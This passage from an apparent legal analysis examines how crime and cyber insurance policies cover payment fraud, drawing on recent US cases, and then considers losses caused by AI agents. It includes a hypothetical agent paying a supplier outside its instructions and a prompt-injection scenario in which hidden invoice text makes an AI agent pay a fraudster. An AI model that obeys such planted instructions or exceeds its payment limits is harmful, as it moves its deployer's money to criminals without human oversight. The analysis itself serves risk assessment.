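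OSD agreed that it could not recover under Rider 17, because the fraudsters had posed as its own finance chief and not as a customer. But it argued that the exclusion did not apply, because the emails went from one OSD account to another and so were sent *within* OSD, not *to* it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, called this "semantics" when it ruled for Hartford on June 18, 2026. It reasoned that the employees who received the emails were part of OSD, so the fraudsters had sent the emails to OSD.

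The judges took OSD's argument from the rest of the bond more seriously. Rider 17's cover was limited to particular senders, and OSD said the exclusion should be too. It also pointed out that the riders on fax and telephone fraud expressly mentioned messages from inside the organisation, while Rider 17 did not. The court replied that the exclusion limited only who received the email and that it could not add a limit on who sent it, so an exclusion may be wider than the cover in the same rider.

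That is a fair reading of the words, but the result was harsh. The telephone rider applied to false instructions that seemed to come from an employee. OSD had no cover because the fraudsters used the finance chief's real email account, but it might have had cover if they had phoned the controller and imitated his voice.

The exclusion applied only because somebody at OSD relied on the email in good faith. It would not have applied if the fraudsters had used a stolen banking password to move the money themselves.

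### The claim against HSB

OSD also had a cyber policy with HSB Specialty. HSB accepted the loss under the policy's social engineering cover, which had a $250,000 sublimit, but refused to pay under its computer fraud cover. In March 2025 the same trial judge who dismissed OSD's claim against Hartford allowed its claim against HSB to continue, according to Simpson Thacher.

HSB's policy covered losses resulting directly from "computer crimes", including the "fraudulent or unauthorized input" of electronic data by someone outside the company. The judge reasoned that sending an email requires the input of data, so each false email could be a computer crime, and each transfer was a direct response to one. The changes to the finance chief's email account were also enough for a computer crime. The policy did not require the fraudsters to get into the wider network or alter any hardware.

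HSB argued that its two covers were mutually exclusive, like those in *SJ Computers*. An amendment to its policy made one part of the social engineering cover exclusive of the computer fraud cover. But HSB had paid under a different part, which contained no such wording. The policyholder could therefore still pursue a claim for several million dollars more than HSB had accepted.

The ruling decided only that OSD had alleged enough for its case to continue. OSD later agreed to drop its claims against HSB, and the trial court dismissed them in July 2025, so no court finally decided whether the computer fraud cover applied. The different outcomes still show the importance of the exclusion, because the same emails caused the same loss under both policies, but HSB had no equivalent of Rider 17's exclusion to rely on for the computer fraud claim.

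### An impostor who became a client

The definition of deception can also leave a company without cover when it claims under the smaller limit. In May 2024 a man calling himself David Casteel emailed the law firm Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, asking it to collect a debt that Mid-Delta Equipment supposedly owed his company, Brooks Machinery. He signed the firm's fee agreement, and two days later the firm received a cheque for $158,850, apparently from Mid-Delta. Insurance Law Alert's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026) reports that the firm, on his instructions, kept a $425 fee and wired him the other $158,425. The cheque then came back unpaid.

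David Casteel was a real person, but he had never dealt with the firm, and there was no debt. The firm claimed under a social engineering endorsement in its cyber policy with Spinnaker. The endorsement covered an impostor's emailed instruction "purporting to be from" an employee or someone who exchanges, or is under contract to exchange, goods or services with the firm for a fee.

In *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi dismissed the claim. The court found the wording clear and held that it did not cover the loss, whichever man was the client. The firm had no contract with the real Casteel, and if the client was the man who signed the agreement, he was not impersonating a client.

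Darwick and Elman (2026), who represented the insurer, describe the firm's claim in *White and Williams LLP Secures Trio of Cyber Coverage Wins* as one for "an entirely fictional transaction". The endorsement did not clearly exclude such frauds, though an insurer may reasonably not want to cover them, since a company has no earlier dealings with the supposed client to check a new request against. Cover depended on whom the email *purported* to come from, and this one purported to come from a client called David Casteel who had signed a fee agreement. An email whose sender falsely claims to be a client should arguably not be treated differently from one that is false only about a bank account.

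The firm did not put the argument this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi noted that the firm had called the clause ambiguous without identifying the ambiguous words. The firm relied on differences between letters from the insurer's side, which the judge thought reflected different views of the facts. The Travelers policy in *SJ Computers* was clearer on this point. It defined a vendor as a business that had supplied goods or services under a "genuine, pre-existing" arrangement, and a newly invented supplier could not meet that definition.

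Blue Compass argued that its loss fell outside its policy's deception clause because it wanted to claim under other cover with a $2,000,000 limit. The law firm's policy defined deception similarly, but the firm argued that its loss fell within the clause because its claim relied on that cover. A narrow definition of deception therefore helps a company that has other cover for the loss and harms one that doesn't.

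### Two payments and one limit

When a loss falls within the deception cover, a company can try to collect the limit more than once. Perry & Perry Builders lost $874,863.70 to an impostor who sent it false bank details that appeared to come from its steel supplier. It made two transfers, of $272,997.45 and $601,866.25, to match two genuine invoices. Its insurers paid $250,000, the policy's "each claim" limit for cyber crime. Perry argued that two transfers made two claims and asked for another $250,000.

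In *Perry & Perry Builders, Inc. v. Cowbell Cyber, Inc.* (2026), Judge Leon Schydlower of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected the argument. The transfers were a minute apart, and he did not think the amount of cover should depend on the company's "own bookkeeping choices". He wrote that, on Perry's reasoning, a company with the right invoices could have split the payment into five and recovered all of it.

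The judge also relied on an endorsement that made the limit the most the insurers would pay "regardless of the number" of cyber crime incidents. This ground is stronger and broader. The bookkeeping argument applies only when a company divides what is really one payment, but the endorsement's cap applied to the whole policy period, so a second fraud by a different criminal six months later would share the same $250,000.

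National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026), which takes the policyholder's side, points out that Perry would have had more than $370,000 in uninsured losses even if it had won.

| Claim | Loss | Larger or additional cover sought | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blue Compass* | $1,251,068.34 | $2,000,000 limits | $100,000 |
| OSD against Hartford | $3,978,728 after recoveries | Computer systems fraud cover | $0 |
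| OSD against HSB | The same loss | Computer fraud cover | Payment under a $250,000 sublimit; remaining claim dropped |
| *SJ Computers* | $593,555 | $1,000,000 limit | $100,000 accepted |
| *Gore* | $158,425 | None; it sought the social engineering cover itself | $0 |
| *Perry & Perry* | $874,863.70 | A second $250,000 | $250,000 |

### Whether the remaining cover is illusory

Policyholders sometimes reply that an exclusion makes their cover illusory, meaning they paid for a promise the insurer will never have to keep. Gail and Walling made a version of this argument for OSD, saying that it had bought cover for computer fraud in one rider and that Hartford was using an exclusion in an unrelated rider to take it away. They also argued that if the two riders conflicted, the bond was ambiguous and Illinois law required the court to favour OSD.

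They could cite *Wynndalco* (2023), in which a liability policy excluded claims under various statutes. The Seventh Circuit found the exclusion ambiguous because it was so broad that it seemed to cancel cover the policy granted elsewhere. Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Declines to Enforce Plain Language of Distribution of Material Exclusion* calls it curious that the court did this while acknowledging that the policy still covered some claims.

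Illinois's own courts have since been less willing to find cover illusory. In *Visual Pak*, an Illinois appeal court held that an exclusion makes cover illusory only if it has the effect of "swallowing" the cover entirely, according to FMG Law's *Seventh Circuit Determines Coverage Not Illusory in Recent Illinois Case*. The Seventh Circuit found that Rider 17's exclusion did not go that far, because Rider 13 still covered every computer fraud that did not involve reliance on an emailed instruction. The judges accepted that the exclusion overlapped with Rider 13, but said that removing part of a policy's cover is "what exclusions do".

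The argument has succeeded where almost no cover remained. Wiley's *Seventh Circuit: Breach of Contract Exclusion Renders E&O Coverage Illusory* describes a 2019 case under Wisconsin law about a company that designed equipment for turning waste into gas. Its professional liability policy excluded claims for breach of contract. Clients normally have a contract with a professional and can usually describe bad work as a breach of it, so the exclusion left the company with no real cover for the risk it had insured against.

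Exclusions for deception are unlikely to fail this test, because computer fraud cover still applies when thieves move the money themselves. Calling cover illusory is even harder when the insurer has paid $100,000, as in *Blue Compass*. A policyholder usually has a better chance arguing from the policy's definitions or from a gap like the one in HSB's policy.

OSD might have had a better argument about Rider 17 itself. Gail and Walling say that OSD has no customers in the ordinary sense, because it manages the estates of failed insurers. If so, it could hardly ever have met the rider's requirement that a false email seem to come from a customer. The likely answer is the Ninth Circuit's in *Cachet*, that a buyer can judge whether narrow cover is worth having. But the exclusion that defeated OSD's claim came with Rider 17, so OSD may have had less cover with the rider than without it.

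## Whether an AI agent counts as a person, an employee or the company itself

In the decisions on deceived employees, a human always made or approved the payment, so the courts had little reason to examine who counts as a "person", "natural person", "employee" or the "insured" under a crime policy. If an AI agent makes the payment instead, cover can depend on those terms, and software may fit only one of them or none.

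### Where the policies require a human being

In law, a "person" is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and owe duties, while a "natural person" is a human being. An AI agent is not a natural person, and it is probably not a person of any kind, because it cannot own property or owe a debt.

Four crime forms show how much can depend on these words: the Travelers policy for Dartmouth's alumni classes; Canton's policy from Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company; Hiscox's *Commercial Crime Insurance Policy*, which insured Adams County, Colorado, in 2018–19; and ACE's *Crime Coverage Section* (2008).

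| Form | Who must be deceived for deception cover | Who must commit the computer fraud | Whose authorised access can exclude cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers | An employee or authorised person, misled by "a natural person" | Usually "a natural person or entity" from outside the company | "A natural person" |
| Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company | An employee with authority to transfer money | "A natural person" other than an employee | "A person or organization" |
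| Hiscox | An employee or executive, misled by "a person" | Not specified | "A person" |
| ACE | No such cover | Not specified | No such exclusion |

All four forms define an employee as a natural person, usually one the company pays and has the right to direct. An AI agent therefore cannot commit employee theft under any of them, even if it sends the company's money elsewhere for reasons of its own. The definitions also exclude any "agent", but there the word means a commercial intermediary such as a broker.

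The same definition limits deception cover. The Travelers form is the strictest, because it requires an employee or authorised person to receive the false message and rely on it, "believing the material fact to be true". Software is not an employee, which is enough for an insurer to refuse a claim when only an AI agent was deceived. The insurer could also argue that software receives and processes messages but doesn't believe them.

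Two less common kinds of cover also apply only to employees. Canton's policy pays up to $500,000 if an employee fails to perform duties "as prescribed by law" and the town loses money as a direct result. Hiscox offers cover, which Adams County did not buy, for an employee who accidentally enters the wrong account number. If either government gave the work to an AI agent, these clauses would not cover the agent's failure or typing error.

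Wording that refers to humans can also narrow an exclusion. Canton's policy has an exclusion much like the one that defeated Cachet's claim. It excludes computer fraud losses that result from "an 'employee' or 'financial institution'" acting on a fraudulent instruction. If an AI agent acts on the instruction, the insurer can rely on this exclusion only by pointing to the bank's part in the transfer.

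Some clauses do not mention a human actor. ACE covers the "unauthorized and fraudulent taking" of money through a computer, without specifying who must take it. Hiscox's computer fraud clause does not cover transfers that required action by "you", the company's staff or "others on your behalf". An AI agent that completes a payment could well be acting on the company's behalf, although a policyholder could reply that "others" means other people, because it follows a list of insureds and employees. Canton's policy defines an "occurrence" to include events "not committed by any person", but that alone does not create cover, because the computer fraud clause still requires a natural person to make the transfer.

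A human being can also act through software. A criminal who uses a voice-cloning program to impersonate a supplier is still a natural person who has misled someone. Similarly, an insurer could argue that a treasurer who instructs an agent is the natural person entering data, so the exclusion for authorised entry applies after all. The word "natural" therefore does not settle every dispute about software, because a court must still decide to whom the software's act should be attributed.

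### How a company acts and what it knows

A company can act only through others, so the law needs rules for which acts and knowledge count as the company's. American courts often consult, but are not bound by, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by a body of judges, lawyers and academics.

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The agent has *actual authority* to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to do so. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose employer tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. He chooses a $150 courier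 over services costing $100 and $75. He probably has authority to do so, because the employer stressed the urgency and set no budget.

*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal has done. Suppose a company introduces its buyer to suppliers and later tells her privately not to order anything over $10,000. If she orders $15,000 of steel from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the company may have to pay, even though she had no actual authority to place the order.

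The law also attributes, or *imputes*, an agent's knowledge to the principal if it is material to the agent's duties. Otherwise a company could avoid being treated as knowing awkward facts by letting only its staff learn them. The Restatement makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal, intending to serve only himself or someone else. If an accountant steals from his employer, for example, his knowledge of the theft is normally not imputed to the employer. The exception does not apply where imputation is needed to protect an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith, or where the company knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

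Crime policies add their own rules about knowledge. Under the Travelers form, a loss counts as discovered when the insured, a partner or a listed manager first becomes aware of facts that suggest it. If one insured company or its managers know something relevant, every company insured under the policy is treated as knowing it. Canton's policy lists "designated persons", including risk managers, officers and human resources staff, whose knowledge counts "for all purposes" of the policy.

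Under these clauses, the listed people's knowledge is enough to give the company "knowledge" of a transfer, but the clauses do not expressly exclude anyone else's. A policyholder might still argue that only the listed people's knowledge counts, and that an AI agent's records do not because no AI agent is on any of these lists. However, in *Taylor & Lieberman*, the Ninth Circuit treated the accounting firm as knowing about transfers that an employee had made, without asking whether she held a senior post.

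### The rules for software

According to the Restatement's comments, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a person. It is an instrument of whoever uses it. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had failed.

Contract law reaches a similar result by statute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms they agreed. The official commentary explains that the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine.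 It also says that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and suggests that courts could interpret the definition to take account of this.

Under Section 14, a company can be bound by a contract that nobody there knew about. Insurance disputes often combine the question of whether a company was bound with the question of what it knew, but an insurer cannot prove that the company knew of an agent's purchase merely by showing that the purchase was binding. The section covers only the formation of contracts, and the Act leaves most business wire transfers to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the standard American law on such payments.

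The leading decision on the knowledge of an automated trader is the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left its market short of orders. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set for when market data was inadequate. Quoine reversed the trades and, when B2C2 sued, argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it.

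The majority of the Court of Appeal decided what B2C2 knew by looking at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade under a mistaken belief, and had not set the fallback price to exploit one, so B2C2 won on its contract claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the prices.

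The majority's approach suits a program that always does what its programmer specified, as the judges emphasised these programs did. It is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. The engineers who trained the model work for another company and know nothing about the deployer's suppliers. The deployer's staff wrote the instructions but could not predict each step the agent would take. If a court followed *Quoine*, it would most naturally examine the knowledge of the staff who set up and supervised the agent, since they act for the deployer and know its business.

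*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned responsibility more than knowledge. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions a "remarkable submission". The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered little evidence.

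A California statute in force since January 2026 takes the same position on civil claims for harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that it did not cause the harm. The statute does not state whether the defendant authorised what the system did.

### Three ways to classify the agent

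Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 and instructs it to pay only suppliers on an approved list. The payment system enforces the limit, but the list exists only in the agent's instructions. At 3 a.m. the agent pays $4,000 to a supplier that isn't on the list, and nobody at the company finds out until morning. Courts could treat the agent as a tool, as something like an employee, or as an outsider.

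| Model | Who authorised the payment | Who knew of it at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The company, if setting up the agent counts as authorising its payments | Nobody, unless general knowledge of what the agent does is enough |
| Something like an employee | Nobody, because the agent broke its instructions | The company, if the agent's information counts as its knowledge |
| Outsider | Nobody | Nobody at the company |

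If the agent is treated as a tool, the company made the payment itself, using software. The Restatement's comment, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and *Moffatt* all support holding the company responsible. But a company can be responsible for a result it did not decide to produce. A factory owner, for example, may have to pay for the damage when a faulty crane drops its load, even though the owner never authorised the drop. To show that the company authorised the $4,000 payment, an insurer must argue that the company did so in advance by giving the agent access to the money.

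This argument is strong for a standing order. A company that arranges to pay its landlord $900 a month authorises each payment and knows about it in advance. The argument is weaker for an agent that chooses the supplier, the amount and the date, because the company knows that the agent will make some payments but not which ones. A tool has no knowledge to impute to the company, so a policy that refers to the company's knowledge of a *transfer* arguably requires that a person knew of that particular transfer.

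An AI agent could be treated as something like an employee. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) supports this analogy for liability to others, where an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. In insurance, the analogy would help a court decide how far the agent's authority extended. The court could ask what a sensible employee would have understood from the same instructions, without having to decide whether software has beliefs. Such an employee would have known not to pay a supplier that was missing from the list.

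The analogy could hurt the same company on the question of what it knew. The agent's records contained the amount and the recipient, so under the ordinary rule of imputation the company would be treated as having known of the payment immediately. The exception for an agent acting against its principal probably wouldn't apply, since the agent was trying to pay the company's bills. Even a misaligned agent may partly serve its deployer, and it may be impossible to prove that it acted only for its own purposes.

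There are good reasons to be wary of taking the analogy this far. An employee has a duty to obey instructions and stay within his authority, and can lose his job if he does not. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that act very fast and whose decisions people cannot interpret. Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify problems that AI agents might cause, but think applying it directly to software is a mistake. They prefer technical controls, such as interfaces that limit which requests an agent can make. The reason for imputation still applies to some extent, because a company should not be able to avoid being treated as knowing something by giving its work to software whose records nobody reads.

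A court would also have to reconcile the analogy with the policy's definition of an employee. It could use agency law to interpret "authorised", which the policies generally leave undefined, but not to treat software as a natural person.

**The agent as an outsider.** *Machines Without Principals* discusses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew, and suggests that at some point it became an agent "of no one". If an AI agent that exceeds its permissions is also an outsider to the company that deployed it, its payments look like an intruder's, because the company neither authorised them nor knew about them.

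The difficulty with the outsider model is that a human employee who breaks a rule, such as a clerk who pays an unapproved supplier, exceeds her authority but still works for the company. The model also depends on which limit matters. In the example, the agent broke a written instruction but stayed within the payment system's limit and used access the company had given it. The comparison with an intruder would be more convincing if the agent had found an employee's password and used it to make the payment.

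Even then, a policyholder who treats the agent as an outsider may not be covered. The Canton policy requires a natural person to have gained unauthorised access, and the Travelers form requires a natural person or entity. The funds transfer clauses generally require "someone" other than the insured to have sent the instruction fraudulently. A policyholder would have to show that software can be "someone" and can commit fraud. The Restatement treats programs as instruments, which counts against the policyholder on both points.

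The tool model has the most legal support. It makes the company responsible for the agent's payments but leaves room to argue that nobody at the company knew about a particular payment. Insurers may therefore be tempted to treat the agent as a tool when discussing authorisation and as an employee when discussing knowledge. Policyholders may be tempted to call it an employee when claiming under deception cover and software when an exclusion refers to a natural person. Either combination may be correct, because clauses differ, but each classification needs support from the wording of the clause in question.

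### Whether rules about third parties apply to insurance

A policyholder can object that most of this law concerns a company's obligations to outsiders, whereas an insurance dispute is about what the insurer promised to pay for. Apparent authority protects suppliers and customers who rely on what a company has led them to believe. *Moffatt* protected a passenger, and California's statute protects people harmed by AI. A company can be bound to a supplier by a payment or purchase that it never authorised in its insurance policy's sense of the word.

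The law of bank transfers supports this objection. Under Article 4A, if a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order can be effective against the customer "whether or not authorized". The bank may therefore be entitled to debit the customer's account for a payment the customer did not authorise. In *Ernst & Haas*, an insurance case, the court drew a similar distinction between starting a wire transfer and authorising a payment.

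The insurer replies that a company has no mind of its own, so words such as "knowledge" and "consent" can apply to it only through a rule of attribution. If the policy does not supply one, a court has to find it elsewhere, most obviously in agency law. The insurer is also a third party in its dealings with the company, so agency law's rule on imputation is relevant to their relationship.

This reply works better for actual authority and imputation than for apparent authority. Actual authority concerns what the company wanted, and imputation concerns what the people acting for it knew. These are also the natural meanings of "authorised" and "knowledge" in a policy. Apparent authority protects someone who relied on the appearance that an agent had authority. An insurer that first learns of a payment when the claim arrives has not relied on the agent's apparent power to make it. A court should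 therefore be slow to treat a payment as authorised under a crime policy merely because the supplier could reasonably have thought it was.

Borrowed rules also cannot override the words the parties chose. "Natural person" is clear, even if its drafters never thought about AI agents, and a court should give it the same meaning in a grant of cover as in an exclusion. "Person", "someone" and "others on your behalf" are less clear. If it is reasonable to read them either with or without software, a court could construe the doubtful wording against the insurer, including software in a grant of cover but not in an exclusion.

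## Losses from an AI agent deceived by a fraudster

In version B of the $400,000 loss, the company's AI agent follows instructions hidden in a fraudster's invoice and pays the money into his account. The invoice appears to come from a regular supplier, and nobody at the company looks at it before the agent pays.

The forecasts below are inferences from policy wording and from cases about people. Version A, in which the fraudster deceives a clerk, is the comparison. Under a policy worded like the one in *Blue Compass*, the company in version A recovers $100,000, because the deception cover applies and an exclusion removes deception losses from the larger agreements.

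### Whether the company authorised the agent's payment

The fraudster in version B used a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer", as a common computer fraud clause requires. The company's main difficulty is that some courts, following *Pestmaster*, also require the transfer to be unauthorised.

The insurer would argue that the company authorised the payment when it gave the agent a login and the power to pay, because software is a tool and its payments are the company's own. It would also point out that the company let the agent change suppliers' bank details, which is the power the fraudster exploited.

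The company would reply that permission to make payments is not approval of every payment. In *Ernst & Haas*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished starting a wire transfer from authorising it. That distinction helps the company less in version A, where a person with the power to pay considered the bill and decided to pay it. In version B nobody made that decision, so the insurer can point only to the decision to set up the agent, and the company set it up to pay suppliers.

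*Mississippi Silicon*, which insurers normally cite for the narrow reading, also helps the company here. The Fifth Circuit wrote that the cover was for cases in which "a computer itself is tricked", which describes version B almost exactly. However, the judges were probably thinking of a hacked system, and they didn't need the remark to decide the case.

A court that follows *Ernst & Haas* or *G&G Oil* should therefore find that the fraudster fraudulently caused the transfer, but one that follows *Pestmaster* might still treat the agent's general permission as authorisation. Even then, the company's case is stronger than in version A. It would be stronger still if the company had told the agent to pay only into accounts on an approved list, because the payment would then have broken an express limit.

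### Hidden text as an entry of data or a change to a program

Other computer fraud clauses require someone to enter data fraudulently into the company's system, or to change its data or programs. Under these clauses, the insurer would rely on *Universal American*, in which New York's highest court refused cover for false medical bills submitted by authorised users. Anyone may email an invoice to the company, so the insurer would argue that the fraudster used an open channel to submit a dishonest document, and that the hidden text is just part of its content.

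The two frauds differ, however, because the one in version B works only on a machine. In *Medidata*, the Second Circuit distinguished *Universal American* by noting that the health insurer could have processed the same false bills on paper, so its computers were incidental. The invoice in version B would be harmless on paper, because a clerk would not see white text on a white page, and one who did would find a strange command rather than a reason to pay.

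Security researchers also treat prompt injection as a weakness in a system. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that required no click from the user and is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An insurer could answer that policies use words in their ordinary sense, and that sending an email is not a break-in in that sense, whatever engineers call it. Leung and colleagues consider it a grey area whether prompt injection is "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy.

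Medidata's policy also covered fraudulent changes to "program logic", but the company using the agent would have a weaker argument under that wording. The hidden text doesn't change the agent's code or the underlying model, and the agent may process the next invoice normally. The company could argue that a deployer controls an agent largely through written instructions, so text that overrides them changes the logic the agent acts on. That argument would be more convincing if the agent saved the fraudster's instruction in its memory and kept following it.

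A court that follows *Medidata* should find a fraudulent entry without deciding what program logic means. New York's own courts could decide either way, because *Universal American* concerned false statements, whereas the hidden text is a command. The company would find it hardest to recover under a clause like Canton's, which requires a natural person to have gained unauthorised access, because the fraudster in version B never logged in to anything.

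### Removing the clerk

Aqua Star's claim failed under the exclusion for data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the system, and that exclusion would also threaten the claim in version A. But in version B the AI agent enters the account number, and an AI agent is not a natural person.

The insurer would then look for a person who entered data earlier in the process. If a clerk had dragged the invoice into the agent's folder, she would arguably have entered data, and the exclusion applies to loss resulting "directly or indirectly" from such an entry. *Aqua Star* suggests that this could be enough to exclude the loss. The insurer could not make this argument if the agent itself collected invoices from the mailbox.

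The lack of a clerk also makes the loss look more direct. *Email Phishing Scams and Computer Fraud Coverage*, a Mealey's article, finds that courts are likely to refuse cover when intervening steps separate the first computer contact from the loss. The insurer can cite the clerk's decisions as intervening steps in version A, but only the agent's operations in version B, where the fraudster dictated the decisive one.

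The company would still have to show when it lost control of the money, since *Interactive Communications* placed the loss at the point where the insured could no longer prevent it. A wire transfer that the bank sends immediately would be a direct loss under most approaches, but the insurer has more room to dispute directness if the payment waits overnight in a queue where an employee could cancel it. Under the proximate cause test the wait should not matter, because the fraudster expected the payment to go through.

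### Funds transfer fraud and what the company knew

In version B, the bank received an instruction from the company's own software, through the company's own login. The insurer would argue that the company issued the instruction, and that funds transfer fraud cover is for losses caused by impostors who deal with the bank.

This argument is strong and doesn't depend on what anyone knew. The company could argue that the fraudster was the real author of the instruction and used the agent much as he might have used a stolen password. But in *Taylor & Lieberman* the Ninth Circuit refused cover partly because the fraudster had written to the accounting firm rather than to its bank. The typical clause probably does not cover version B.

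The company has a better claim if the clause covers any fraudulent transfer made without its knowledge or consent, as Mississippi Silicon's did. Three employees knew about the transfers in that case, whereas in version B only the agent's records contained the amount and the account number. The insurer would have to treat the agent like an employee to count those records as the company's knowledge, but crime policies usually define employees as natural persons.

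The insurer might do better to argue that the company consented in advance. "Without knowledge or consent" most naturally means without either, so consent alone would defeat the claim. The company can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers but never agreed to send their money to someone else. That reply should succeed if the court requires consent to the particular transfer, and *Mississippi Silicon* applies the knowledge-or-consent test to the transfer.

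A forgery clause like the one in Valero Title's policy might suit the company even better. The Fifth Circuit found a forgery in that case because an employee's instruction to the bank repeated account details that the fraudster had supplied. The agent's instruction also repeats the fraudster's details, and in version B no employee has seen it.

### Whether the fraudster misled a person

Insurers often argue that payment fraud falls under a policy's deception (social engineering) cover. *Social Engineering in the Age of AI*, an advisory from the insurance broker McGriff, describes an organisation that lost money after someone updated payment details. Its crime policy had separate covers for funds transfer fraud, computer theft and social engineering, and the insurer argued for social engineering, which had a lower limit.

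In version B, that argument depends on the definition of deception fraud. The *Blue Compass* policy, as the Fifth Circuit quotes it, defined it as "the intentional misleading of a person" by an impostor. The clerk is that person in version A, but nobody read the invoice in version B. If software is not a person, there was no deception fraud under that definition, and the $100,000 cover does not apply.

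But the exclusion uses the same definition. It removes losses resulting from deception fraud from the $2,000,000 agreements, so it does not apply if there was no deception fraud. The company's loss would still have to fall within one of those agreements. If it did, the company would recover $350,000, $250,000 more than the deception cover pays.

The insurer can reply, with good reason, that the fraudster misled the company through its software. A company is a person in law, and the policy's drafters wrote "a person" where other insurers write "a natural person". Insurers' own descriptions of AI fit this argument. Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026), a marketing article from a cyber insurance provider, calls AI "a tool of the business", even when it causes a loss by acting autonomously. If the company makes payments through this tool, it arguably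 also reads its correspondence through it.

This reply has three weaknesses. First, the definition distinguishes the "person" whom the fraudster misleads from the "Insured" whom he induces to pay, which suggests that the "person" is a human being acting for the company. Second, misleading someone ordinarily means giving them a false belief, and nobody at the company believed anything about this invoice. A man who uses a metal disc to get a drink from a vending machine has cheated its owner, but few people would say he had misled the owner about the disc. Third, the hidden text is an order to pay into a certain account, and a person could obey it without believing anything false.

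The insurer could also appeal to the purpose of the policy. Its drafters set a low limit for frauds in which the company is tricked into handing over money, and a high limit for thefts in which the thief takes it. Version B looks like the first kind. It would be strange if a company paying the same premium could raise its recovery from $100,000 to $350,000 by replacing a clerk with software.

That is a reasonable account of what the insurer wanted, but insurers have won many of these cases by holding policyholders to the literal wording. The Seventh Circuit refused to read an unwritten limit into Hartford's exclusion, although this left the defrauded policyholder with nothing. An insurer that wants "a person" to include software is asking a court to go beyond the literal wording, which the Seventh Circuit would not do for Hartford's policyholder. The insurer's purpose is also debatable, since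 computer fraud cover has always been meant for at least some manipulation of machines.

Insurers' statements may not settle the matter either. In *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, an article for the broker WTW, Wells (2026) reports that crime insurers still suggest that AI will not affect recovery for an otherwise covered claim, but advises companies to check that their deception cover does not require a "natural person" to have made the fraudulent instruction. These comments concern criminals who use AI, not companies whose AI is deceived. Under the Texas rules that the Fifth Circuit applied in *Blue Compass*, a court may consider the parties' interpretations only after it has found the policy ambiguous.

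The company's reading of the *Blue Compass* definition is slightly better. The deception cover should clearly not apply to version B if the policy has stricter wording, such as the Travelers requirement that an employee or other authorised person rely on a message and believe it.

A company could lose this advantage by negotiating for the wrong amendment. *AI, Deepfakes, and Coverage Drift* (Bennett and King, 2025) advises policyholders that when an AI tool deals with customers, its outputs should count as the acts of an insured "employee" or "vendor". That advice is about liability insurance, where it makes sense. But in a crime policy like the one in *Blue Compass*, treating the agent as an employee would help bring version B within both the deception cover and the exclusion.

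### Exclusions that do not require a deceived person

The argument that an AI agent is not a person works only if the exclusion depends on a person having been misled. Hartford's exclusion, as Carlton Fields quotes it, applied when the insured had paid in good faith and "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction" sent by email. Under that wording, it is the insured organisation that relies on the instruction, and a hidden command is more obviously an "instruction" than an ordinary false invoice.

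The company is unlikely to succeed if it argues that good faith and reliance are states of mind, which software does not have. An organisation acts in good faith if the people running it are honest, and in the ordinary business sense it relies on an instruction if its systems act on that instruction. Under Hartford's wording, the company in version B would probably lose its computer fraud claim. It would also recover nothing under the rider's own cover, which required the email to appear to come from a customer.

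Whether the loss is covered might depend on where the fraudster put the hidden text. The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, which takes the policyholders' side, points out that on Hartford's reading there might have been cover if the hacker had used an internal chat or a document instead of email. An invoice attached to an email probably counts as reaching the company by email. If the fraudster uploaded the same invoice to a supplier portal, or the agent found the text on a web page, the exclusion would not apply.

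A cyber policy can also cover deception without mentioning a deceived person. One policy, which Coalition arranged under English law for the town council of Barton-upon-Humber, defines funds transfer fraud as a fraudulent electronic instruction sent "to you or your financial institution" by someone impersonating the insured or one of its business contacts (Coalition, 2026). An agent's receipt of the invoice should be enough, because "you" includes the council itself. This cover is limited to £62,500, a quarter of the policy's overall limit of £250,000. The policyholder can therefore be fairly sure of a small payment, but cannot argue that this cover and its lower limit do not apply because nobody was deceived.

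### What the company would recover

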